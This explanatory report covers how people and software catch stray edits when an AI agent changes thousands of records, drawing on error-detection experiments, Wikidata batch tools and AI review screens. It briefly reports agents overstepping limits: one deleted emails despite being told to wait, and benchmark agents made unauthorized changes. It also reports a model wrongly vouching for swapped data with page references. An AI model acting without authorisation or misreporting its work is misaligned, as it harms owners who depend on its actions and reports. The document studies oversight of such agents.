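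Catching the contract named invoice.pdf is more like checking a formula, where the inspector must work out what the cell should contain. But spreadsheet experiments are too optimistic in one respect, because people miss more errors when errors are rare, and eight in one spreadsheet is not rare. The 60 percent average probably doesn't include those extra misses.

Neither kind of experiment gives a rate that applies directly to a bulk edit. If a reader had a 30 percent chance of missing each visible error, they would catch all three of the mailbox's stray edits only about a third of the time (0.7³), even after opening every attachment.

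### Language models reading for errors

A language model can read thousands of rows in less than four hours, so the owner might have one check the list. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test from autumn 2024. A researcher had copied facts and passages from documents about planning policy into a table. The team put deliberate errors into the entries for 10 documents and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare the table carefully with the originals.

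| Planted error | Cells affected | Cells flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong publication date | 10 | 1 |
| Wrong type of policy objective | 7 | 0 |
| Contents swapped between rows or columns | 40 | 0 |
| Unrelated passage inserted | 4 | 1 |

The paper's own total is 2 of 39 errors, so it apparently counted some groups of swapped cells as single errors. Claude reported the swapped cells as correct and gave page numbers for them. In a bulk edit, a swap like this could give one customer another customer's address, and the model's page references would reassure a reader.

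The test was small and deliberately simple. Claude had to check five documents at once while following several pages of instructions, and Stewart-Evans and colleagues suggest this may have hurt its performance. Checking one row against one document is easier.

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, ran a larger test with 145 errors planted in 55 research manuscripts. Each error contradicted something else in its manuscript. In one type, for example, the abstract gives a speed-up of 2.5 times while the results still give the original 2.25. Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large found an average of 12.1 percent of the errors when asked for an ordinary review, and 22.2 percent when also told to check numbers and figures against the rest of the manuscript. They found fewer errors when given the figures as well as the text.

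Those rates are probably too low for current models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Pixtral version that Alharbi used both date from 2024, and agents have since become far better at office tasks such as those in WorkBench. But completing a task and noticing someone else's mistake are different skills, so that progress doesn't show how many mistakes newer models would notice. Anyone who wants to rely on a newer model as a checker can plant errors in a copy of their data and count how many it finds.

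### False alarms and shared blind spots

A checker that flags many correct rows gives the reader another long list to check. Before planting any errors, Stewart-Evans and colleagues had Claude review the original table, in which a second person had found no significant mistakes. Claude suggested 15 corrections to citation details and 38 additional passages. The researcher thought only 12 of the 53 suggestions were potentially useful, and many of the others repeated what the table already contained.

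When errors are rare, most flags can be false even if the false alarm rate is low. If a model wrongly flags 1 percent of correct rows and catches two of the mailbox's three visible stray edits, the owner gets about 52 flags, of which two are real. Checking those is still far better than reading 5,000 rows. To look for the overlooked invoice too, the model would have to check the 15,000 unchanged messages, which would add about 150 false alarms.

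A second model helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. In Alharbi's tests with text only and no instruction to verify, Pixtral found 36 percent of the contradictory numbers and Qwen found 1 percent, so using both would find at most 37 percent. Pixtral found 67 percent of the invalid statistical claims and Qwen found 28 percent, so together they would find between 67 and 95 percent, depending on how many they both caught. Neither model found any of the errors that reversed a trend, such as "accuracy degrades with depth" where the tables show an improvement, so using both would not have helped with those.

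Older checking software had a similar weakness. In the 2010 study of natural spreadsheet errors, two inspection programs flagged errors in only 5 of 970 opportunities. They did best on the kinds of errors that people also found easiest to spot, so they did little to make up for human weaknesses.

For the mailbox, an ordinary program that applies the stated rule catches every stray edit except the contract. A language model would help most by opening each attachment and judging whether it is an invoice. Using a different model from the one that made the edits might help, but the contract could mislead both.

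### Shorter lists

Removing rows that are almost certainly correct saves time and makes errors more common among those that remain. If a filter cuts the mailbox list to 100 rows and keeps all three stray edits, their share rises from 0.06 to 3 percent. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift towards answering "absent" grew with the difference in target frequency, which suggests that even a partial increase in frequency should help.

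Splitting the list into pages doesn't change the share of rows that contain errors. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists similar changes that failed in experiments. Showing half of the items at a time didn't reduce people's tendency to miss rare targets, and neither did showing them which parts of the display they hadn't looked at. Making people wait before answering didn't eliminate it. Results are mixed on whether a second searcher helps.

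A filter can also remove stray edits. Suppose a reader would catch 70 percent of the stray edits in the full list and 90 percent of those left in the filtered list. The reader would then catch more with the filtered list only if the filter keeps more than about 78 percent of the stray edits (0.7/0.9).

Portugal has used a filter like this for claims from people who made their homes more energy-efficient. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that handled about 80,000 applications, each with more than 80 items for a reviewer to check. GPT-4o read the invoices and other documents, and the system compared their contents with what the applicant had entered. It marked matching items as needing no verification and sent mismatches to a person.

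In a test on 200 applications, reviewers could skip about 76 percent of the checks, and the system rarely overlooked a real error. After the system was introduced, reviewers' productivity rose by 20.1 percent and the share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8 to 20.4 percent. The fall in appeals suggests that decisions improved, but it doesn't show how many wrong entries reviewers missed. Some reviewers lost confidence in the system after it made mistakes, though these were mostly minor errors or false alerts.

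Another remedy is to change the question people are asked. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which people had to pick the item that most resembled the target, whether or not a target was present. This eliminated the effect of rarity, but it would be impractical at an airport, where screeners would have to pick out a suspicious item for every passenger. The effect returned in another experiment, which also asked people to decide whether the item they had picked was a real target.

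It might suit a bulk edit better. A reader could pick the most doubtful row on each page of 100 and open those 50 messages. Opening them would settle the question without relying on another quick judgment. This could catch the message from 2024, but probably not the contract, because nothing in the contract's row looks doubtful.

### Planted test errors

Airports in many countries keep screeners alert by projecting fake weapons into the X-ray images of real bags, then telling the screener the image was a test. A program could do the same with a change list by adding rows with known errors. The errors should exist only in the list, so nobody has to remove them from the mailbox.

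Becker and colleagues tested the idea in four experiments in which students looked for rare letters among similar shapes. In the first, each block had 250 ordinary displays, 10 percent of which contained a target. Students found a larger share of the targets in these displays when the researchers added 50 test displays that always had a target and showed them the answer afterwards. In a later experiment, this share rose from 68.7 to 74.4 percent. False alarms stayed rare throughout.

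The benefit depended on which targets the researchers planted. When people searched for both T and O but every planted target was a T, they found more of the real Ts but no more of the real Os. Eye tracking in another experiment showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the target planted more often. Planting wrong labels in a change list might therefore make readers look harder at labels without helping them notice a wrong date.

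Chen and Howe got less encouraging results when they compared test targets with the system used for breast screening in Victoria, Australia, where two people read each image and a third settles disagreements. In the alternative, one person read each real image and spent the time saved on test images, which raised the share of images with a target from 4 to 44 percent. In their more realistic experiment, people using the alternative found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and they were only about as good at telling images with a target from images without one. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

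*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues had earlier tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, and that only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more rare ones. The bursts also increased false alarms, but these are more acceptable in a mailbox than in a hospital, because a false alarm in a mailbox only means opening one more message.

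The number of test errors is a bigger problem. A sixth of the displays in Becker and colleagues' first experiment were tests. At that proportion, a list of 5,000 rows would need 1,000 extra test rows, which would take 50 minutes to read at three seconds a row. A list of 100 would need only 20.

Planting even a few errors can show how well someone is reading. If the owner finds 14 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate is that they would catch 70 percent of similar real errors, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 46 to 88 percent. The estimate doesn't cover other kinds of error. A program can easily invent a wrong label or date, but to test whether the owner catches misjudged edits, it would need contracts that could easily be mistaken for invoices. To test whether the owner catches missed edits, it would have to include unchanged messages in the list.

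## Pages for reviewing a whole batch: Wikidata and business software

The readers in those experiments did not already know the items they were checking. On Wikidata, a free database of facts that anyone can edit, some people who come across a bulk edit know the entries it changed. Wikidata's volunteers also have a web page for each batch of edits, where they can see roughly what the batch did, discuss it and undo it.

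Wikidata has more than 120 million entries and receives 300 to 1,100 edits a minute, according to *WiDiff* (Cortés, Ehrlinger and colleagues, 2026). According to the paper *Wikidata* (2018), batch tools accounted for about 60 percent of the edits by humans, although fewer than 5 percent of human editors used them.

### From a spreadsheet to thousands of entries

Each Wikidata entry describes one thing, such as a person or a town, and has an identifier beginning with Q. A statement links the entry to a value through a property, whose identifier begins with P. *From Spreadsheet to Wikidata with QuickStatements* (Matthews, 2018) explains how to add a birthplace to the entries for a list of people born in Birmingham. A volunteer makes a three-column spreadsheet in which each row contains a person's identifier, P19 (place of birth) and Q2256 (Birmingham). The volunteer then pastes the columns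 into QuickStatements, a tool that turns each row into an edit.

Since the last two columns never vary, mistakes are most likely in the first. Names are often ambiguous. Matthews found 41 places called Springfield on Wikidata, for example. Choosing the wrong Springfield means both editing a town that is out of scope and missing the one that should have been edited.

OpenRefine, a program for cleaning up tables, helps with this matching, which its users call reconciliation. It looks for Wikidata entries that fit the names in a column. The user then builds a template that turns each row into statements, and either uploads the edits directly or exports them to QuickStatements.

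QuickStatements shows the planned edits in readable form before the user clicks Run, and has a Stop button during the run, according to *Help:QuickStatements*. QuickStatements takes about a second per statement, and OpenRefine settles at about 60 edits a minute, so 5,000 edits take roughly 83 minutes with either tool. A user watching the edits appear has time to notice a systematic error and stop the run, but not to check every edit.

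### Warnings before the upload

OpenRefine checks the planned edits against each property's rules. One type of rule sets the format of a value, so a single malformed identifier among 5,000 should trigger a warning. OpenRefine's *Quality assurance for Wikibase uploads* also lists checks for missing references, stray spaces and entries that refer to themselves.

To keep these checks fast, OpenRefine runs them before it retrieves the entries' current contents, so it can't detect a conflict with a fact already on Wikidata. If a property should have only one value, OpenRefine warns the user when the batch adds two, but not when the batch adds one and the entry already has another. OpenRefine's *Overview of Wikibase support* explains that if a batch adds a birth date to the wrong person, the new date becomes a second statement next to the old one, without a warning.

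Users can ignore the warnings and upload anyway. OpenRefine advises them to check their matches first, and suggests three ways to do so:

- measuring how similar each original name is to the name of the matched entry
- comparing other values in the table with those on Wikidata
- counting the matched entries by type

The third check could reveal a single stray match. If a list of 2,400 people includes one who shares a name with a racehorse, the count might show 2,399 humans and one horse. The check can't catch a wrong match to another person, but comparing birth dates might, if both the table and the entry include a birth date.

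OpenRefine's preview shows each planned edit, but not always clearly. In the forum thread *Could it be made more obvious in Preview that an update*, a beginner who wanted to add one statement and delete two others from a set of entries wasn't sure whether a dark gray background meant deletion. QuickStatements uses colored ADD and DEL labels.

A correct preview also doesn't guarantee a correct result. Another thread, *Some edits not done*, describes an upload that missed three of the 21 entries it should have updated, although the preview had shown the edits correctly. In an upload of 5,000, three missed edits would be much harder to spot without comparing the finished entries with the plan.

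### A batch that matched the wrong people

In *Download reversions*, the Wikidata volunteer Rachel_Helps describes uploading a batch with about 2,400 matched entries. A separate matching tool supplied 711 of the matches, and OpenRefine supplied about 1,300, of which at least several hundred were wrong. Other Wikidata users reverted some of the edits because they concerned the wrong person, and Rachel_Helps removed every link the batch had added as an official website.

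OpenRefine's automatic rules don't check whether a row refers to the right person, and a birth date can be correctly formatted but on the wrong entry. A small random sample would probably have revealed the problem. If 300 of the 2,400 matches were wrong, a random sample of 20 would include at least one wrong match about 93 percent of the time. Rachel_Helps concluded afterwards that the test batch should have been smaller.

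### What the batch page shows

OpenRefine and QuickStatements add a batch identifier to the summary of each edit. EditGroups, a tool that volunteers introduced in 2018, scans Wikidata's recent changes for these identifiers and groups the edits that belong together. According to a feature request on Wikimedia Phabricator, where developers of Wikidata and related projects track their work, EditGroups' batch pages give an overview of the batch, start a discussion page about it with some details already filled in, and let users undo all its edits.

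The overview shows how many edits the batch made and how many new entries it created. Tags show the kinds of action in the batch, the languages of any names or descriptions it changed, and the properties it added. EditGroups' *Batch tagging* says this information should let reviewers spot potential problems without reviewing individual edits.

Tags can reveal some stray edits. In the Birmingham batch, every edit should add a place of birth, so the page should have one property tag. If one row contains P1082 (population) by mistake, a second property tag appears. The extra tag is like the unexpected cell in a transition table, except that it doesn't show how many edits it covers. A wrong birthplace wouldn't change the tags, because they record the property and not its value.

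Even an unexpected property may go untagged. EditGroups gets most of its information from edit summaries, but some summaries don't identify what changed. For those edits, it inspects only a sample, on the assumption that "a batch will generally do the same sort of change on many items". That assumption holds even for a batch with one stray edit, but a small sample will probably miss that edit.

The choice of upload tool therefore affects what a reviewer can see. QuickStatements makes a separate edit for each addition, so an entry's history shows each step. OpenRefine combines all its changes to an entry into one edit, which is faster and keeps the history short. But OpenRefine's *Uploading edits to Wikibase* warns that when an edit contains several changes, its automatic summary doesn't clearly describe them. Users have to write a useful summary themselves, one for the whole batch, so it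 describes what they meant to do on every entry.

A batch page can also be incomplete. EditGroups misses edits if it stops following Wikidata's changes for too long, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *The EditGroups tool needs new maintainer(s)*. Someone reviewing the batch from that page could therefore overlook a stray edit.

### When other people revert part of a batch

EditGroups counts the undone edits in each batch. EditGroups' *Reverting batches* says that many manual reversals may point to a systematic problem, in which case undoing the entire batch might be best. The reversals in Rachel_Helps's upload did point to a wider problem, as several hundred matches were wrong.

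The count is much less useful when only one edit is wrong. Suppose a volunteer adds 5,000 birthplaces and gets one wrong. Someone who knows that entry may correct it, perhaps years later. The batch page would then show one reverted edit in 5,000, or 0.02 percent, which wouldn't suggest a problem with the batch.

One reversal might be normal for a good batch. Cortés and colleagues measured how often editors reversed changes to a statement's rank, which marks it as preferred, normal or deprecated. Within four weeks, 0.07 percent of promotions and 0.14 percent of deprecations had been reversed. At those rates, 5,000 edits would have about four to seven reversals. The figures cover only rank changes, by both people and bots, and there seem to be no published rates for whole batches.

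Cortés and colleagues suggest that these low reversal rates are a sign of reliability. The rates could also be low because few people checked the changes, as may happen when a batch covers entries that hardly anyone visits.

The count also leaves out many corrections, because EditGroups detects a reversal only when someone uses Wikidata's undo function. Deleting the wrong statement by hand, or using the rollback or restore functions, doesn't change the count. The count can also be too high, because an edit still counts as reverted after someone has reinstated it.

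A list of the batch's edits is more useful than the count. Users can download it as a table with a column showing whether EditGroups has detected a reversal of each edit. The owner of the birthplace batch could filter this column to find the corrected entry. If the mistake came from two people having the same name, the owner could then check other common names in the batch. Another forum user explained to Rachel_Helps how to link the downloaded table to the original OpenRefine project to see which matches other people had rejected.

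### Undoing a whole batch

EditGroups undoes a batch as a whole, and its documentation lists undoing only some of the edits as a possible improvement. Undoing the whole batch suits systematic errors. In *I need to reverse all Wikibase uploads/QIDs*, EllyL reported that OpenRefine had shown uploads as failed when they had gone through, and that repeated attempts had created many duplicate entries. A forum user advised undoing each batch completely. If one of 5,000 birthplaces is wrong, undoing the batch would also remove the 4,999 correct ones, so it makes more sense to undo the single edit in the entry's own history.

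Volunteers have also reversed systematic errors on a much larger scale. People had made 1,488,983 changes with a computer-aided tagging tool on Wikimedia Commons, a collection of free images and other media. The Wikimedia Foundation evaluated the quality of these edits and shut the tool down. After a discussion, the community decided to reverse the changes in bulk, and a bot did so, according to *User:SchlurcherBot/Mass revert computer-aided tagging*. The bot skipped tags that someone had already removed and changes by users who had opted out. The remaining changes must have included some correct tags, but separating them from the wrong ones would have meant reviewing more than a million edits.

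Undoing a batch is itself a bulk edit, and it can miss items. If EditGroups can't undo an edit, it skips it and continues with the rest, because its developers reason that someone has usually corrected the problem already. But an undo can also fail because it conflicts with a later edit, and the original mistake may then remain. After undoing a batch of 5,000 edits, the owner should therefore check any that EditGroups couldn't undo. Only an administrator can undo batches that created or deleted entries.

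The undo function also broke for about two months. During that time, people tried 105 times to undo 74 batches containing 93,735 edits and succeeded with only three, a developer reported in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Create a Edit group extension*. The developer worried that the tool gave people the false impression that they could still undo their batches. The 74 batches averaged about 1,270 edits, although batches that people want to undo may not be typical. QuickStatements can handle up to about 25,000 simple statements in one background batch.

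Someone who approves a mass change because they can undo it later should first test the undo on a few items. Even a working undo helps only after someone notices the error.

### OpenStreetMap's rules for automated edits

OpenStreetMap, a free map of the world that volunteers maintain, asks people to discuss a mass edit before making it. Its *Automated Edits code of conduct* covers bots, imports, and search-and-replace commands when nobody reviews each object individually. Before such an edit, the person planning it should publish a page that explains the reason for the change and describes in detail how the program will choose objects and change them. They should then discuss the plan with the people it affects, such as mappers in the affected country or specialists in public transport. Any later change to the plan's scope needs a new discussion.

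This resembles writing down a rule before an agent starts work, but many people can review the rule, and some of them know about exceptions its author has never encountered. Two examples in the code of conduct show why such review matters. The tag "playground=swingy" looks like a misspelling of "swing", but the mapper may have meant "springy", a different piece of playground equipment. The tag "building=houseq" probably comes from someone who typed Q, a keyboard shortcut for squaring a building's corners, while the cursor was in a text field. Removing the letter fixes the tag but doesn't square the corners.

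A program that replaced every "swingy" with "swing" would therefore wrongly edit some playgrounds. Someone who has mapped playgrounds might recognize the problem from the rule alone.

Discussing the rule doesn't catch mistakes in carrying it out, because the published description stays correct even if the program skips an object or changes one in the wrong country. Under the code of conduct, authors should therefore also start with a small number of edits, keep the data needed to reverse them, and label them as automated.

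The code of conduct also recommends grouping edits by small region, with descriptions such as "fixed highway tags in Orange County", because the map's history is hard to read when every edit has its own entry or one entry covers the whole planet. LAPIS grouped matches that looked alike, but grouping by region brings together changes that the same local people can judge. An agent that updates 5,000 customer records could similarly group them by the salesperson responsible, who is the person most likely to notice an error in a customer's details.

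The code of conduct doesn't require discussion for fixing obvious typing errors, vandalism or one's own work, but it tells people to ask if they have any doubt. OpenStreetMap's *Automated edits* adds that other mappers may revert an undiscussed mass edit without discussion, and warns that reversing a mass edit is difficult once people have changed the same objects again. Neither page gives figures on how many errors the discussions prevent.

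### Review screens in business software

A person who orders a bulk edit in a company often doesn't have thousands of volunteers to correct it later, so they depend more on what the software shows them at the time. Three products that use AI to update many records or pages differ considerably in what they show.

Agentforce Grid, from the customer-management company Salesforce, looks like a spreadsheet. Each row is a customer record or another item, and each column is one step of the work. The tutorial in Salesforce's *Explore Data with Agentforce Grid* works as follows:

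1. The user imports five customer accounts.
2. A second column has an AI model write a summary of each account.
3. A third column has a model convert the summary to a simpler text format.
4. A "Record Update" column copies the result into each account's description when the user clicks "Save and Run".

In the tutorial, the user checks the result by opening one of the five updated accounts and reading its description. In an update of 5,000 accounts, the same check would still cover only one. The grid shows the new text before the last step, so a careful user can read it in advance. It doesn't show the old description beside the new one, but the user could add the old one as another column before the update, as the tutorial does with the account's identifier.

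Salesforce's *Trying to Scale Beyond ‘One-Off’ AI Tasks* promotes Grid for work on thousands of records. It describes a customer who used to rerun an entire process, check a handful of results and hope for the best. Salesforce claims that Grid makes it easy to compare results and to look back through the columns to see where a process went wrong. This should help users explain a bad result they have already found, but it may not help them find one bad row among thousands. The article gives no measurements of either.

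Kontent.ai makes software for managing websites and other content, with an AI agent named Aiko. In *The “show me first” pattern for high-risk operations*, Farkasova warns that a request to rewrite 50 product descriptions might affect 75, and recommends four steps: the user asks Aiko to list the items, checks the list, asks to see the proposed changes, and only then tells Aiko to make them. For a large set, the user checks a sample first.

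In the example, Aiko finds 40 old article drafts. The user judges 40 plausible, given how much the team writes each month, and looks at some of the articles. Aiko then proposes refreshing 15 and archiving 25. From the count, the user could notice a serious misunderstanding, such as 75 items when they expected 50, but not one article that Aiko should have kept, because 39 or 41 would seem just as plausible as 40.

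The separate list of 25 articles to archive is more useful, since a person can read 25 titles. After an edit, Aiko also highlights the differences in each item, with deletions in red and additions in green. The item's version history records that the change came through Aiko. But the user has to ask for the first two checks; otherwise, in Farkasova's scenario, Aiko makes the changes immediately. Summer Yue's agent had also been told to wait, and it deleted the emails anyway.

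Sitecore, another maker of content software, shows users proposed changes for approval before saving them, according to its *Review AI-proposed changes in the Chat interface*. A review card displays the current and proposed values, labels each change as an update or a new value, and may cross out the text being replaced. The user can edit a proposal, skip it, decline everything, or apply the changes. Saved changes stay unpublished until the user publishes them.

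This matches how people worked in Miller and Marshall's experiments, where users wanted to adjust the whole set and approve it once. The card also shows both values for each change, so a wrong value is at least visible. But the card's usefulness depends on its length. Sitecore illustrates it with fields such as a page's title and description, and doesn't explain what a user would see after asking for changes to 5,000 pages. If the card listed them all, the user would have the same problem as anyone reading a full diff.

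The table compares the features that the three companies describe.

| Product | Number of items | Groups | Old and new values | Way to reverse the changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agentforce Grid | one row per item | none described | new value shown; user can add a column for the old one | none described |
| Kontent.ai's Aiko | given when the user asks for matching items | by proposed action, if the user asks | highlighted in each item after editing | version history for each item |
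| Sitecore's chat | none described | none described | side by side before saving | user can decline before saving |

None of these guides mentions confidence scores, a filter for unusual changes or an undo button for the whole batch. The products may have such features elsewhere, but a user who follows the instructions won't encounter them. EditGroups can undo a whole batch and counts reversals, but its volunteer maintainers have struggled to keep it running.

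These products also make edits that are harder to summarize than changed labels. If Grid writes new descriptions for 5,000 accounts, every description is different, so a transition table would be as long as a full list. Checking the edits against a stated rule could confirm that only the description field changed, but it couldn't catch a factual error, such as a renewed contract described as canceled.

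A program could check part of this if the model put key facts in their own columns. For example, the model could extract the contract's status from each new description, and the program could compare it with the status in the customer's record and list any mismatches. Grid's columns seem well suited to this, but the user would have to set up the comparison, and it would cover only the facts they thought to include.

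## Which kinds of summary reveal a single stray edit

No single kind of summary reveals all four stray edits in the example mailbox. The table compares eight kinds. The out-of-scope edit is the message from 2024, the wrong-value edit is the message labeled Internal, the missed edit is the overlooked invoice, and the misjudged edit is the contract named invoice.pdf.

"Shown" means the summary singles out the message, alone or in a short list. "Hidden" means even a careful reader couldn't find it from the summary. "Depends" means the result varies with the settings, chance or the reader's attention.

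| Summary | Out-of-scope edit | Wrong-value edit | Missed edit | Misjudged edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Totals | hidden: one of thousands in a count | depends: Internal rises by one, which new mail could explain | hidden: one of 3,000 still in Billing | hidden: one of thousands in a count |
| Transition table | depends: has its own cell only if the table is split by year | shown: has its own cell | hidden: one of 3,000 still in Billing | hidden: one of 4,999 in its cell |
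| Groups by kind | depends: a singleton only if the year splits groups | shown: a singleton | hidden: groups contain only changes | hidden: in the largest group |
| Outlier highlighting | depends: stands out only if the date is a feature | shown: has an unusual new label | hidden: the program looks only at changes | hidden: has the same features as correct edits |
| Inferred rules with exceptions and residuals | depends: a residual, or a match if the rule is too broad | shown: an exception and a residual | depends: one of two exceptions, or of 1,001 if the rule is too broad | hidden: counts as a match |
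| Stated-rule check | shown: fails the date test | shown: has the wrong new label | shown: the program also checks unchanged messages | hidden: meets every condition |
| Random sample of 100 changes | depends: 2% chance | depends: 2% chance | hidden: not among the changes | depends: 2% chance, if the reader opens the attachment |
| Full list of changes | depends: one row in 5,000 | depends: one row in 5,000, but easier to spot | hidden: has no row | depends: its row looks correct |

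### Why some edits show and others disappear

A stray edit is easy to see when the summary gives it its own line and has few other lines. The transition table has only two lines once its empty cells are left out, and one of them is for the message labeled Internal. The totals include that message in a count of 2,001. The full list also gives it its own line, but among 4,999 others, so the reader has to spot it.

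Percentages hide single items as effectively as counts do. Loh and Kim's fictional reviewer notices that a rule's accuracy is below 100 percent, then opens the separate tab that lists its exceptions. A rule for the mailbox with 4,998 matches and two exceptions is 99.96 percent accurate. If the screen rounded this to 100, the reader would have no reason to open the tab.

A summary's level of detail also affects whether it reveals a stray edit. LSdiff's add-on for Eclipse offers six levels. At the class level, it merges all the methods added to or deleted from a class into one entry, which shows only that the class changed. The reviewer would presumably learn that TXTRecord had changed but not that one of its methods was left behind. An agent that reports only "5,000 messages updated" gives even less detail.

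A summary can reveal a missed edit only if the program examines the unchanged items and picks out those that resemble the changed ones or fit the rule. Counting all the unchanged items together hides the missed edit. In He and colleagues' demonstration, ChARLES draws the employees whose bonuses stayed the same as a striped rectangle. A similar picture of the mailbox would have a striped rectangle for 15,000 messages, with the overlooked invoice somewhere inside it. *Critics*, by Zhang, Song and Kim, describes a screen that picks out such items in code. It lists the correct changes under "Matching Locations" and the places that fit only the old version of the template under "Inconsistent Locations".

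Finding a misjudged edit requires someone or something to read the content. Miller and Marshall wrote that their tool would ideally produce two groups, one with everything that should change and one with everything that shouldn't, but that this was impossible without understanding what the user meant. Their example was the word "program", which can refer to software or to a schedule of events. Capital letters and neighboring words may not separate the two meanings.

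An instruction supplies some of the intent that their editor lacked. Checking the mailbox against the stated rule separates messages that should have changed from those that shouldn't, and misclassifies only the contract. A person or a language model has to open the attachment to correct that error.

### What each method has to be told

Totals and transition tables require only the name of the field to count. A random sample requires only a list of the changes, with no need to choose a field.

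Grouping and outlier highlighting need features to compare. The text editor LAPIS could generate these automatically, but it could not determine that a message's year matters more than the hour it arrived. With ChARLES, the user names the column to explain and limits how many columns the conditions and formulas may use (three and two, respectively, in the demonstration). LSdiff has four settings, which limit its rules and search.

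None of these settings describes the task. Kim and Notkin report that one of the engineers who tried LSdiff's output said, "You can't infer the intent of a programmer, but this is pretty close." That may be good enough for understanding a colleague's work. However, a stray edit is a small difference between what the agent did and what the owner intended, and a program that infers the intention from the agent's work may miss it.

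With Critics, the reviewer supplies some of the intention by picking a correct change and deciding which details may vary. A check against stated rules requires the most detail about what was intended. In Agent-Diff, a benchmark by Pysklo and colleagues, each condition specifies a kind of change, a table, the required values and the expected number of such changes.

The stated-rule check takes extra work, but it is the only method in the table with three cells marked "shown", and none of its cells depends on luck or settings. This assumes that the rule is right, which a user can't take for granted, since even benchmark designers make mistakes in their rules.

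### Whether errors have to be rare

Outlier highlighting and inferred rules work only when errors are rare, because they treat the majority of edits as the standard. Random samples and people reading the full list do better when errors are common.

A random sample is worth combining with a list of unusual edits, because the list should reveal a single mislabeled message and the sample should reveal the problem if 4,000 are mislabeled. Checking the edits against a stated rule works equally well for one error or 4,000, if the rule can detect them.

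### How much a person has to read

Most of the summaries of the mailbox are short. The transition table has two lines, and grouping by label and year produces three groups. The stated-rule check flags three messages. The inferred rule, if it includes the year, comes with the same three, although one of them appears as both an exception and a residual. The longer summaries are the sample, with 100 messages, and the full list, with 5,000.

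Short lists stay useful only if a fair share of their entries are real errors. Programmers who look for broken patterns get many false alarms because people often break them on purpose. Zhang cites a study by Juergens and colleagues, who inspected 1,427 sets of duplicated code in five large systems and found that more than half had been edited inconsistently. Developers confirmed that just over a quarter of these were both accidental and bugs, so most were apparently deliberate or harmless.

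A bulk edit made from one instruction should have fewer deliberate exceptions than code that several people have maintained for years, but it can still have some, such as disputed invoices that the owner wants to keep in Billing. Zhang also describes a remedy, a program by Lo and colleagues that shows the programmer a few suspected inconsistencies at a time and uses the answers to refine the rest. After the owner dismisses two or three disputed invoices, a similar program could offer to set aside the others with the same note.

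### What researchers have tested

Researchers have tested several of these methods on people, including grouping, outlier highlighting, Critics' templates and reading every item. They tested LSdiff mainly by measuring how many changes its rules covered, and also asked five engineers for their opinions. Benchmarks have applied stated-rule checks to thousands of runs by AI agents, but they don't measure what an ordinary user would do with a list of violations. The chance that a random sample includes a stray edit can be calculated. Nobody seems to have tested whether people notice one wrong edit in a table of totals or a transition table.

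Users' opinions are a poor substitute for tests of accuracy. Miller and Marshall's participants were generally very positive about grouping and neutral about the conventional interface, but grouping made them significantly more accurate in only one of four tasks.

### A combined summary for the mailbox

The strengths of these methods suggest a summary with five parts, in this order:

1. The scope and count state the rule in plain words and how many messages fit it, changed, or both.
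2. The rule violations list every message that differs from what the rule requires.
3. The singletons and small groups list unusual changes that passed the check.
4. The transition table counts the changes by old and new label.
5. A random sample gives the owner 100 messages to open from the largest group.

This summary is pieced together from the separate cases, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It puts the unusual edits before the largest group, unlike Miller and Marshall's interface.

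#### Scope and count

The obvious opening line would be that 5,000 messages fit the rule and the agent changed 5,000. Both figures are correct, and together they are misleading, because the agent changed one message that didn't fit and left out one that did. The summary should give four counts:

| | Changed | Unchanged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fits the rule | 4,999 | 1 |
| Doesn't fit the rule | 1 | 14,999 |

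Unlike a line such as "task complete", these counts show separately whether the agent did everything the owner asked and whether it did anything else. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 achieved the user's goal almost equally often, in 88.1 and 87.6 percent of runs, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorized changes in 7.5 percent of runs and DeepSeek in 23.9 percent.

This part should also name the fields and apps the program compared, since a change outside them can't appear in the summary. In the same benchmark, agents made unauthorized changes in 9.4 percent of runs when the item was largely isolated and in 21 percent when related items were in other apps. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, warn that an approved database update can leave behind a notification nobody approved. Pysklo and colleagues treat notifications as irrelevant to their benchmark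 because the agent can't see them. That is reasonable for scoring agents, but the owner of a mailbox would want to know if 5,000 suppliers had received an email.

#### Rule violations

The second part lists the message from 2024, the message labeled Internal and the overlooked invoice. Each line should give the sender, the date, the attachment's name, the old and new labels, and the part of the rule that the message breaks. A note such as "Dated 2024; the rule covers 2025" shows the owner what to check, which a warning color or a score would not.

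If this list runs to hundreds of messages, the program should group them by the condition they break, so the owner can deal with each group as a whole.

#### Singletons and small groups

Grouping the changes by old label, new label and year produces two groups with only one change each. The check has already flagged both changes, so the program can leave them out here, and the third part of this summary is empty.

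The list of rare changes is still worth including because it doesn't depend on the rule being right. Suppose the rule required each invoice to leave Billing but didn't specify the new label. The message labeled Internal would pass the check, but it would still appear in the list as the only message that moved there. The program should therefore group changes by some details that the rule doesn't mention. The type of sender might be a good choice, since an attachment from a law firm is less likely to be an invoice than one from a supplier. The program should use few enough of these details to keep the list short.

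#### The transition table

The two lines of the transition table are evidence that there was no other kind of move. If the agent had also swapped labels between two groups of messages, the table would have extra lines, even if a badly written rule had allowed the swap. The table reveals no new error here, because the owner has already seen the message labeled Internal.

#### The random sample

For the last part, an ordinary program draws 100 messages at random from the 4,998 messages from 2025 that moved from Billing to Invoices. The owner opens each attachment. The sample will probably miss the contract, so its main purpose is to find common misjudged edits.

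An owner with less time could open 20, which would usually still be enough to reveal an error in a tenth of the messages.

### How much work this takes and what could still get through

The owner reads ten short entries: the rule, four counts, three violations and two lines of the transition table. They then open the three violations and the 100 messages in the sample, about 2 percent of the changed messages. If each message takes half a minute, the review takes a little over 50 minutes, nearly all of it spent on the sample. With a sample of 20, it takes about 12 minutes.

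The owner would see three of the four stray edits in the first few lines but would probably miss the fourth, the contract. A language model could read all the attachments and add doubtful ones to the violations, but it would raise false alarms and might itself mistake the contract for an invoice.

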